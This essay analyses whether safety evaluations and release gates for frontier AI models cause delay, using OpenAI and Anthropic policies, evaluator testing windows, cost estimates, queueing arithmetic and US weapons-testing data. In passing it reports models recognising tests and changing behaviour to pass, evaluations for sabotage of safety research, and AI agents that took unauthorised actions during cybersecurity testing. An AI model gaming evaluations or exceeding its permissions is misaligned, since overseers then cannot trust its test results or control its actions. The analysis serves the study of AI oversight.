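# Do extra safety evaluations and gates cause delay, disruption or risky workarounds?

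## What is a safety gate, and how could one do harm?

A safety gate is a point that a project may not pass until a stated test or approval is complete. Gates are common where mistakes can kill people or cost a lot of money. For example, a regulator must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and a new drug must complete its trials before pharmacies can sell it. Developers of large AI models adopted the idea in 2023, mostly voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025. Nine of them named conditions for holding back a release, and eight named conditions for stopping development of a model.

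A safety evaluation tests whether a system can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Researchers might ask a model to troubleshoot a step in growing a pathogen and have biologists grade the answer, or put the model in a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. A safeguard is a measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model. An external evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models. The best known are METR, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

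An evaluation is a gate only if somebody has to wait for the result before going ahead, and the result might stop them. A developer can run many evaluations without having a gate if it would release the model whatever they show.

The argument for gates, as Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that the size of the risk from AI depends on which safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. The argument against any particular gate is that it has drawbacks, which may outweigh its benefits.

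### One model, from training to release

OpenAI has written down its steps in more detail than most, so a model there makes a convenient example. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model's life has three stages: research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when outsiders get it. Moving from one stage to the next requires a safety review. (The reviews start this early partly because a model can do damage inside the company, before any customer has touched it.)

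The first check now comes during training. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, the first and longest stage, and in it the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the system's risks, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

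The best-documented gate comes before a model's release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, above which the model may have reached one of two dangerous levels, "High" or "Critical". "High" means that the model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. "Critical" means that it may open a new route. To learn what an attacker could extract, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, which they sometimes have to make just for the test.

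The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend nothing more, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive is slower work: experts attacking the model by hand, a laboratory study, an assessment by an external evaluator. If the model has crossed a threshold, the panel receives a report on the safeguards, then recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes the same pattern more generally as testing, then fixes, then more testing before anyone decides on release.

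The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the panel. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members. So the people under commercial pressure to avoid a late release can approve the release themselves, and can overrule the panel without breaking any rule. Some of this may soon be out of date, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was redrafting the framework in August. OpenAI's account from November still includes the panel and the board committee.

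External evaluators test models at the developer's invitation. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's dangerous capabilities when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". No law requires OpenAI to do more; NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AISI offers its expertise to help develop common standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

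Anthropic's different arrangement shows why the definition of a gate matters. The main document under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a Risk Report, which covers all the company's publicly deployed models and comes out every three to six months rather than with each release. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in choosing the board. Both must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

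The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was clearly a gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current text still requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so the critic thezvi goes a little too far in writing, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the third version contains "no pre-deployment gate mechanism". But an approval with no pass mark is weaker than a test that the model must pass. Amodei has suggested a firmer gate for the whole industry. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes it as a checkpoint system in which a model that reaches a defined capability level would need evidence of specific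 safety properties before it could advance.

### Three complaints and four costs

People who object to another check usually have one of three things in mind.

The first harm is delay. For example, a family's new flat is finished but stands empty for three weeks because the building inspector has no free appointment.

A different complaint is that a safety check causes disruption, by doing damage and by setting off a chain of further work. For example, a plumber might pressure-test the old pipes in a house and burst a joint that would have held for years at normal pressure. He opens the wall to reach the joint, finds damp, and calls in a second contractor.

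A gate can also lead to workarounds, which are ways of getting the work done that skip, weaken or sidestep the check. Suppose a firm requires a second signature on any purchase above £500, and a busy manager splits an £800 order in two to avoid it. Little time is lost, but the firm now has less control over its spending than it thinks.

Delay mostly costs money and postpones benefits, so a gate can be defensible despite a fair amount of it. Disruption and risky workarounds are more serious because, when they occur, the check may have left the project less safe than it would have been with no check.

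All three complaints tend to run together costs that have different causes. It helps to split them into four.

**Running the test** takes staff time, computing, experts' fees, and the effort of giving an external evaluator access. If the test would not have been run without the gate, the gate causes all of this extra work and expense.

**Waiting for the result** also counts as part of the gate, but only to the extent that something sits idle. If engineers spend the two weeks writing documentation they had to write anyway, the wait delays nothing. Some gates consist only of waiting. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successors, and ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version.

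**Fixing a real fault**, usually called remediation, includes testing again afterwards. It is often potentially the largest cost, and the one people most often attribute to the wrong cause. The fault existed before the test, which only changed when the developer found out about it. The gate is therefore responsible only for the difference between the cost of repairing the fault now and the cost of whatever would have happened otherwise. That difference can be negative, since a weakness is generally cheaper to repair before many people depend on the product. The exception is when a gate forces the repair of something that would never have hurt anybody. That money is wasted because of the standard the gate enforces, even though the test itself may have worked perfectly.

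**Chasing a false alarm** means responding to a test result that signals a danger that isn't there. People investigate, hold meetings and may build an unneeded safeguard, and the gate causes all of this work. Better test design can reduce it, but a developer that wants to miss few real dangers has to accept some false alarms. OpenAI says it wants tests with both high precision (most alarms are real) and high recall (most real dangers raise an alarm). With a given test, lowering the alarm threshold to improve recall will usually reduce precision.

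With AI, it is unusually hard to tell a real fault from a false alarm. Suppose a test suggests that a model could help a novice make a weapon, the developer adds a filter, and no attack follows. The filter may have stopped an attack, but it is also possible that nobody was going to try one, or that the model's advice would have failed in the laboratory. The absence of an attack fits all three explanations equally well, so the filter's critics and defenders have no evidence that would settle whether it was a waste or prevented a catastrophe.

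### The project that nobody sees

Sorting the costs requires a comparison with the same project, run by the same people at the same time, without the added check. If T₁ is the release date with the check and T₀ is the release date without it, the check caused a delay of T₁ − T₀. The developer observes only one of these dates, and statisticians call the other a counterfactual. Similarly, the benefit is the harm that would have occurred without the check minus the harm that occurred with it.

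Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and adds a new two-week test, which reveals a real weakness. Engineers take five weeks to repair it and a repeat test takes one more, so the model comes out on 26 April, eight weeks later than the company planned. How much of that delay did the new test cause?

- If an older check, also due to report in mid-March, would have caught the same weakness, the new test added nothing.
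- If the data centre could not have served customers before May anyway, it again added nothing, whatever it found.
- If a customer would have discovered the weakness in June, the eight weeks stand in place of a repair under public pressure, and possibly a withdrawal of the model.
- If nobody would ever have found the weakness or suffered from it, the full eight weeks are a loss.

The diary is the same in each case, so someone who has only the diary can't tell the cases apart, and outsiders mostly don't have the diary.

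A gate's effects are hard to isolate, partly because frontier models are so expensive that no company trains two and sends only one through the gate. Comparing this year's releases with last year's doesn't help much, because developers add checks as their models become more dangerous, so a slower release may be due to the added checks or to a more difficult model.

Secrecy also makes T₀ hard to work out. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases, but does not estimate when those models would have come out under the old ones. In its framework, it promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for a release decision, but not the originally planned date. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing happens inside the companies. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators,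 told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". External reviewers see more but cannot always pass it on. Anthropic forbids its reviewers to disclose confidential details, such as a model's cost. Four outside groups signed agreements in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI, on terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Those terms may be reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they were not written to let anyone work out T₀.

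A company's own account of why a product was late is weak evidence, because the company has reasons to distort it. Blaming safety tests looks better than blaming a failed training run, and a developer that wants lighter regulation benefits if testing seems slow. A developer trying to attract impatient investors has a reason to understate any delay from testing.

### Evidence from elsewhere, and its limits

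Other fields have had better chances to compare projects with and without a gate. In medicine, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the extra test, and use the group without it to estimate the missing T₀. Software companies keep records of very large numbers of small changes, only some of which went through an approval step. Aviation, nuclear power and defence rarely offer experiments, but they have decades of inspections and accident reports, written by people who had time to find out what went wrong.

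Evidence from other industries probably applies best to AI when it concerns how people behave. An engineer with a deadline and a form that seems pointless is in much the same position at an AI company as at a hospital or an airline, and queues form wherever inspectors are scarce. Findings about how often a given test is right, or how often a given system fails, apply much less well.

One reason is that AI models change within months, so what an evaluator learned about one may not hold for its successor. A reactor may run for forty years under rules that change slowly, which gives inspectors time to learn which tests are useful. AISI says that recent progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage the risk. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.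 Evaluators also told NPR they worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass, a problem that inspectors of reactor pipes don't have.

The other reason is that there are no past cases of the worst outcomes to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks only new dangers, meaning those that nobody could cause in the same way with older tools. A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of such events is low. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence). A hundred releases without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only a risk above roughly 3 per cent per release, which is far too high for harm this severe, and even that assumes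 the next model resembles the last hundred.

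## How much time and money do safety evaluations of AI models take?

Running the test is the easiest of the four costs to measure. Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long the testing took, and a few people have tried to estimate what it costs in money.

### How long do external evaluators get?

The testing window is the time an external evaluator has with a model before the decision that the test results are meant to inform. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares actual windows with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators often get far less.

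The table below lists some of the testing windows that are public. Two come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. One is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the other is its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of the others come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. An AI model compiled that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so those rows deserve a little less trust. The conversion to business days is approximate.

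| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published window | Business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | about 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | about 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
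| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | about 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | less than a week | 5 or fewer | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | about 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | about 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
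| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | about 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | Anthropic |

Every window in the table is shorter than 20 business days. The longest is METR's three weeks of testing GPT-5. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the release, it had the model for the full 20 business days, but miclchen could not establish from public documents whether it did.

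The windows show no steady trend over these two years, but they are a poor sample. Many developers never publish a duration, and a developer that allowed only two days has little reason to disclose it.

According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks, try simple attacks, and find the obvious weaknesses. The evaluator usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, or repeat a run that failed. A rushed evaluation is therefore more likely to miss a real danger. It may also raise more false alarms, because the evaluator has no time to check surprising results.

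Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful case because two evaluators had short windows and only one of them could report anything. The UK institute already had tests for whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. It ran them over three working days and found no sabotage. It also warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at telling a test from real use. (Shown one conversation of each kind, Opus 4.6 correctly picked out the test 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.)

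Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results meant much. Better experiments would have taken "a significant amount of time", so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence either way. Apollo and Anthropic both spent time on the tests and learned almost nothing about the model's alignment.

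Having little time with a model is less of a problem when the evaluator has other sources of information. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It used its ten days with the model for a few extra tests. This approach saves a lot of time, but it makes METR's conclusion depend on Anthropic's figures.

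Small updates may also need less work. METR had already studied GPT-5 and concluded that further small steps from similar models were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was checking. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that the new model was such a step. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for models much more capable than their predecessors.

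If outside evaluators get more time to test a model, the developer's employees have to supervise them for longer, and the release may be delayed. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before they release it, so an evaluator who starts four weeks ahead may test a version rather different from the final product.

### Did OpenAI cut its testing from months to days?

The best-known claim that testing time has shrunk comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one current tester's view that OpenAI should have been more cautious with newer models, not less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialised data to see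 how dangerous someone else could make them, but had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Some critics objected that testers were seeing unfinished versions of the models, and OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the ones it released. It also pointed out that no agreed standard requires the retraining tests.

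The comparison between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 is uncertain. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but the GPT-4 system card doesn't state how long any of them had the model. METR said its work on o3 took three weeks, which agrees with OpenAI's figure of 15 days if OpenAI counted only working days. So some testers of o3 had more than a few days, and the newspaper's sources may have been describing other groups.

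Still, I would not put the whole drop down to a difference in counting.

Outside testers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, much longer than any testing period in the table. Testers still reported being short of time in July 2026, when some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

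It is harder to see how long developers spend on their own internal tests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), retelling a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that the model might help someone make biological weapons. He told them to take the time they needed to test it rigorously. After nearly a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. A week was enough to settle this urgent question, but the staff already had full access to the model and knew it well.

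### What does a set of tests cost?

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, November 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations would cost around $235,000. That was 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3 per cent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson worked for an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and favoured mandatory testing. She called the calculation "back-of-the-napkin", but even if the tests cost ten times as much, they would come to only 1.2 per cent of Gemini's training cost.

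The estimate is now two years old, and the tests have become more demanding. The computing bill for an automated test is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each, times the price of an attempt. To use invented prices, if a model tries 100 short questions ten times each and each attempt costs one cent, the bill is $10. If the tasks are long pieces of software work that cost $20 an attempt, the bill is $20,000. Evaluators have to move towards longer and harder tasks because the best models now score so highly on routine ones that their scores no longer distinguish them. Axios reports that benchmarks of hacking skill are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing.

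Some tests also need ingredients that are expensive in themselves. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that to do this responsibly his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. At those prices, three to five flaws would cost more than Wilson's whole budget. (Canal was quoting a market price, not describing a purchase. One AI company told him that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet, which would save money but has obvious dangers.)

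Developers don't always pay for outside testing. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer's budget therefore understates the total cost of testing.

### Where do the EU's €400,000 and 17 per cent come from?

Opponents of European regulation have quoted much larger numbers, warning that the AI Act could cost a firm up to €400,000 or add up to 17 per cent to the cost of developing an AI system. Both numbers go back to a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and its partners prepared for the European Commission.

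The draft law would require record-keeping, human oversight and other measures for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The researchers estimated that meeting all the requirements would cost about €29,000 for a system that cost about €170,000 to develop, or 17 per cent of the development cost. Separately, they estimated that a firm with no quality management system (a formal set of procedures for checking its own work) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, setup and a year's maintenance would total roughly €400,000.

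The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, made the figures widely known later in 2021, when it warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could lose 40 per cent of its profit if it deployed a high-risk system. CEPS researchers objected that this misread their study. The 17 per cent applies only to a firm that does none of the required work already, and the €400,000 only to one that has to build a quality management system from scratch. Both figures apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up just 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications.

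These estimates are of little use for working out the cost of testing frontier models, which are subject to separate duties under the Act. Most of the estimated cost is for paperwork and procedures, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the price of the system. Applying the 17 per cent to Gemini's training cost would give about $32 million, well over a hundred times Wilson's estimate, and there is no reason to think the percentage holds at that scale.

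### How many people has safety work taken from other projects?

Staff may cost more than the tests they run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the company's models and the second includes some senior technical leaders. If 100 people in the second group each cost the company $500,000 a year (an assumption, not a published figure), that move alone would redirect $50 million of staff time a year, about 200 times Wilson's estimate.

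Anthropic reported these numbers itself, and they cover much more than testing. The employees are working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of this work is fixing problems, and a careful company would have had to do some of it without any gate. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal. Amodei called the related postponements "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

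Computing capacity is harder to account for. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work on their models during the summer. The cost of these pauses depends on whether the companies used the idle chips for other projects. Anthropic also temporarily stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after its agents had taken unauthorised actions, so not all the effort went into evaluation.

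### Which resource is scarce?

Price is the smallest constraint on a large developer's testing. Even if the tests cost much more than Wilson's figure, they would cost little compared with training, and a company that can reassign 100 technical staff can afford more evaluations. Money is a bigger problem for the evaluators, especially when a test needs zero-days or a lot of computing.

Access looks like the scarcest resource, because the developer controls it and evaluators can't replace it with money or skill. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the *Financial Times* for this and adds that similar American organizations did get access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*,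 reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. The institute is a government body with tests ready to run, so a lack of money or expertise doesn't explain why it had no time to test Mythos 5.1.

Access can also come with conditions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and a version that METR calls "railfree". But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why evaluators get short windows and limited access.

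The shortage of computing is partly due to limited access to the model. Testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation. Ten days under a tight cap may allow less testing than three days without one, so the testing windows in the table can't be compared exactly.

A longer testing window helps only if the evaluator has staff free to use it. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that the slow part is inventing tests that a model won't recognise as tests, and starting earlier would help with this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wants external testing to happen during training, mainly because a misaligned model could do harm before release. This would also give evaluators more time without moving the release date, although they would have to repeat some tests on the finished model.

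## Does testing cause delay, or do the problems it finds?

Starting earlier helps because a test delays a launch only if the launch has to wait for it. Most projects have several jobs going at once, so the launch date depends on the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order, which project managers call the critical path. A job off that path has slack, meaning it can run late by a certain amount without delaying the launch.

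### When does a test hold up a launch?

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and needs four weeks to write the documentation and get its servers ready. An evaluator tests the model during the first three of those weeks. If the evaluator finds nothing wrong, the test adds no delay, because it ends a week before the other work does.

Now suppose the test reveals a fault at the end of the third week. Engineers need two weeks to fix it and the evaluator needs another week to test the repair, so the model is ready after six weeks instead of four, and the launch slips by two weeks. The fault caused this delay, since the same test on a sound model would not have delayed the launch, but the company may well blame safety testing.

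The table shows how the answer depends on how long the test takes and when the fault appears. In every row, launch preparation takes four weeks, and the repair and retest take three.

| What happens | Testing and repairs end | Launch | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week test, no fault | week 3 | week 4 | none |
| Three-week test, fault appears at the end | week 6 | week 6 | two weeks, from the fault |
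| Three-week test, fault appears after one week | week 4 | week 4 | none |
| Five-week test, no fault | week 5 | week 5 | one week, from the test |
| Five-week test, fault appears at the end | week 8 | week 8 | four weeks: one from the test, three from the fault |

In the third row, engineers make the repair in weeks two and three while the evaluator finishes the rest of the test, and the evaluator checks the repair in week four. So even when a fault causes a delay, how long it lasts depends on when someone finds the fault, and it is fair to criticize any gate that leaves all the testing to the end.

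A test can also start to delay launches even if the test itself doesn't change. If a developer learns to prepare a launch in two weeks instead of four, a three-week test that used to cause no delay now holds up the launch by a week. This may already be happening in AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If the rest of the work speeds up and evaluation doesn't, tests that fitted into last year's schedule will start to cause delays.

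### What happens when evaluators are busy?

A three-week test can hold up a launch by much more than three weeks if the evaluator can't start straight away. The simplest model of a queue has one evaluator, requests that arrive at random, and tests whose lengths vary at random around an average. Let *u* be the share of time that the evaluator is busy. The chance that a new client finds exactly *n* others ahead of it, counting the one whose test is under way, is (1 − *u*)*uⁿ*. The average number ahead works out at *u*/(1 − *u*). Each of those clients takes up one test length on average, so the average wait before a test begins is:

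*u*/(1 − *u*) test lengths

When an evaluator is busy half the time, clients wait one test length on average. The average wait rises to 4 test lengths when the evaluator is busy 80 per cent of the time, and to 19 at 95 per cent. If a test takes three weeks, those two longer waits are 12 and 57 weeks.

Waiting times rise steeply as an evaluator nears full capacity. Suppose an evaluator can do 20 tests a year, each lasting about two and a half weeks. With 16 requests a year, the evaluator is busy 80 per cent of the time and clients wait about ten weeks on average. With 19 requests, the evaluator is busy 95 per cent of the time and the average wait eventually grows to almost a year, because there are hardly any free weeks in which to catch up after several requests arrive together.

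Real waits would differ. If every test took exactly the same time, the average wait would halve, to 2 test lengths when the evaluator is busy 80 per cent of the time and 9.5 when it is busy 95 per cent of the time. Two interchangeable evaluators who share one queue, each busy 80 per cent of the time, would cut the wait from 4 test lengths to about 1.8. AI evaluators can share less of their work, because an expert on biological weapons can't take over a test of hacking skill. Developers could also shorten waits by booking ahead, since they know roughly when a model will be ready. But if several developers launch at once to keep up with one another, waits will be longer than if models arrived at random times.

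The formula also assumes that the client waits, and an AI developer with a fixed launch date won't. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 June and plans to launch on 22 June. The evaluator needs three weeks but is busy with another client until 15 June. Either the launch moves to 6 July, or the evaluator gets one week instead of three.

Developers have strong reasons to release models on schedule. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify the valuations at which they planned to sell shares. She also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, on which the companies will have to earn a profit.

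If AI releases went ahead on schedule despite a queue for evaluators, the shortage would instead shorten testing windows and leave results as limited as Apollo's on Claude Opus 4.6. So a lack of delays caused by testing is poor evidence that AI has enough evaluators.

### Why did 115 weapons programmes run late?

American weapons programmes have less freedom to cut a test short. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee operational testing, the trial of weapons in realistic combat conditions. According to *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, a major programme needs DOT&E to approve its test plan, and DOT&E reports on the results before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. A shortage of test equipment is therefore more likely to delay that decision than to shorten the test.

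Some programme offices complained that the testers imposed undue requirements, and in 2011 Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered an independent assessment. The team reviewed 40 programmes with significant delays. Problems found in testing caused delays in 37 of them, according to a memo quoted in *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011). Military Periscope (2011) adds that only seven had delays related to testing itself. The delays from problems were much longer. Carter signed the memo with J. Michael Gilmore, who ran DOT&E. Carter's signature makes the result more credible, because the managers who wanted to blame the testers worked on the acquisition side, which he ran.

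DOT&E repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). It selected programmes from the 320 it was then overseeing that were at least six months late and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. After it excluded a small number of secret programmes, 115 case studies remained, with delays of up to 15 years. The table below shows how DOT&E sorted the causes. Its rows add up to more than 115 because most programmes had more than one cause.

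| Cause of delay | Programmes | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problem that came to light in a test | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problem in conducting the test | 26 | 23% |

Of the 87 programmes in the top row, 38 had problems only in developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on the design. Another 17 had problems only in operational testing, and 32 had them in both. Problems in conducting the test were the least common cause of delay and, according to DOT&E's annual report, were "never the sole reason" for one.

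Those 26 programmes are the closest example in this data of programmes queuing for tests. Sixteen of them were among the Navy's 43 programmes in the study, a rate of 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for all other programmes. Operational testing at sea needs real crews on real ships, firing at targets that behave like enemy weapons, and many of the problems arose because crews, ships or targets were not available. For the LPD 17, a ship that carries Marines, DOT&E recorded a shortage of both targets and Marines.

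The study is good evidence that faults delay more weapons than badly run tests do, but weaker evidence that testing itself takes little time. DOT&E's category "problems in test conduct" covers tests that went wrong, for example because an instrument failed or a test range was full. If a programme planned two years of tests and finished them on schedule, it would have no delay for DOT&E to explain, even if one year would have been enough. DOT&E also didn't divide the lost months between causes, so a programme that lost five years to a faulty engine and a month to a missing target would count once under each cause.

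A late production decision didn't always delay the weapon. The decision for the Patriot PAC-3 missile system was 15 years late, partly because operational tests in 2002 showed that it fell short of some key requirements. The Army still bought missiles, and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. Patriot did well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the tests, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The decision for the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries. The Pentagon eventually cancelled the decision for the LPD 17 ships, and the Navy still bought every ship in the class. Adding up these delays would therefore greatly overstate how long the armed forces went without the equipment.

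DOT&E had a stake in the answer. Inside Defense noted at the time that the briefing could help the office's supporters in Congress, who were expecting a fight over its independence. An earlier DOT&E briefing (2011) has the file name "Testing Doesn't Cost, It Pays", so the office had already taken a position. Defense Industry Daily's *DOTE to Acquisition Community* called the conclusion "self-protective" but true "as long as you test the right things".

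DOT&E counted a programme in the top row whenever a test revealed a problem that the programme had to address before moving on. The count doesn't distinguish a missile that would have missed its target in battle from one that narrowly failed a requirement that didn't matter to soldiers.

GAO, which had no testing office to defend, looked more directly at whether testers ask for too much. DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes between 2010 and 2014, and officials in the armed services told GAO that 42 of them (9 per cent) had had a significant dispute with DOT&E over testing. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and judged that DOT&E had valid and substantive concerns in all ten, although service officials thought that some of the tests went beyond what was necessary.

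Three of the ten disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Settling the disputes over a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer and the F-35 fighter involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs. The third was about whether the Navy could postpone for several years a test of the CVN 78 aircraft carrier's ability to survive an attack, to avoid disrupting the ship's deployment. The other seven disputes had more limited effects. GAO deliberately chose the worst cases, so three in ten is probably too high a rate for the 42, and much too high for the 454. But an average would largely hide the risk to a programme manager of a very expensive dispute.

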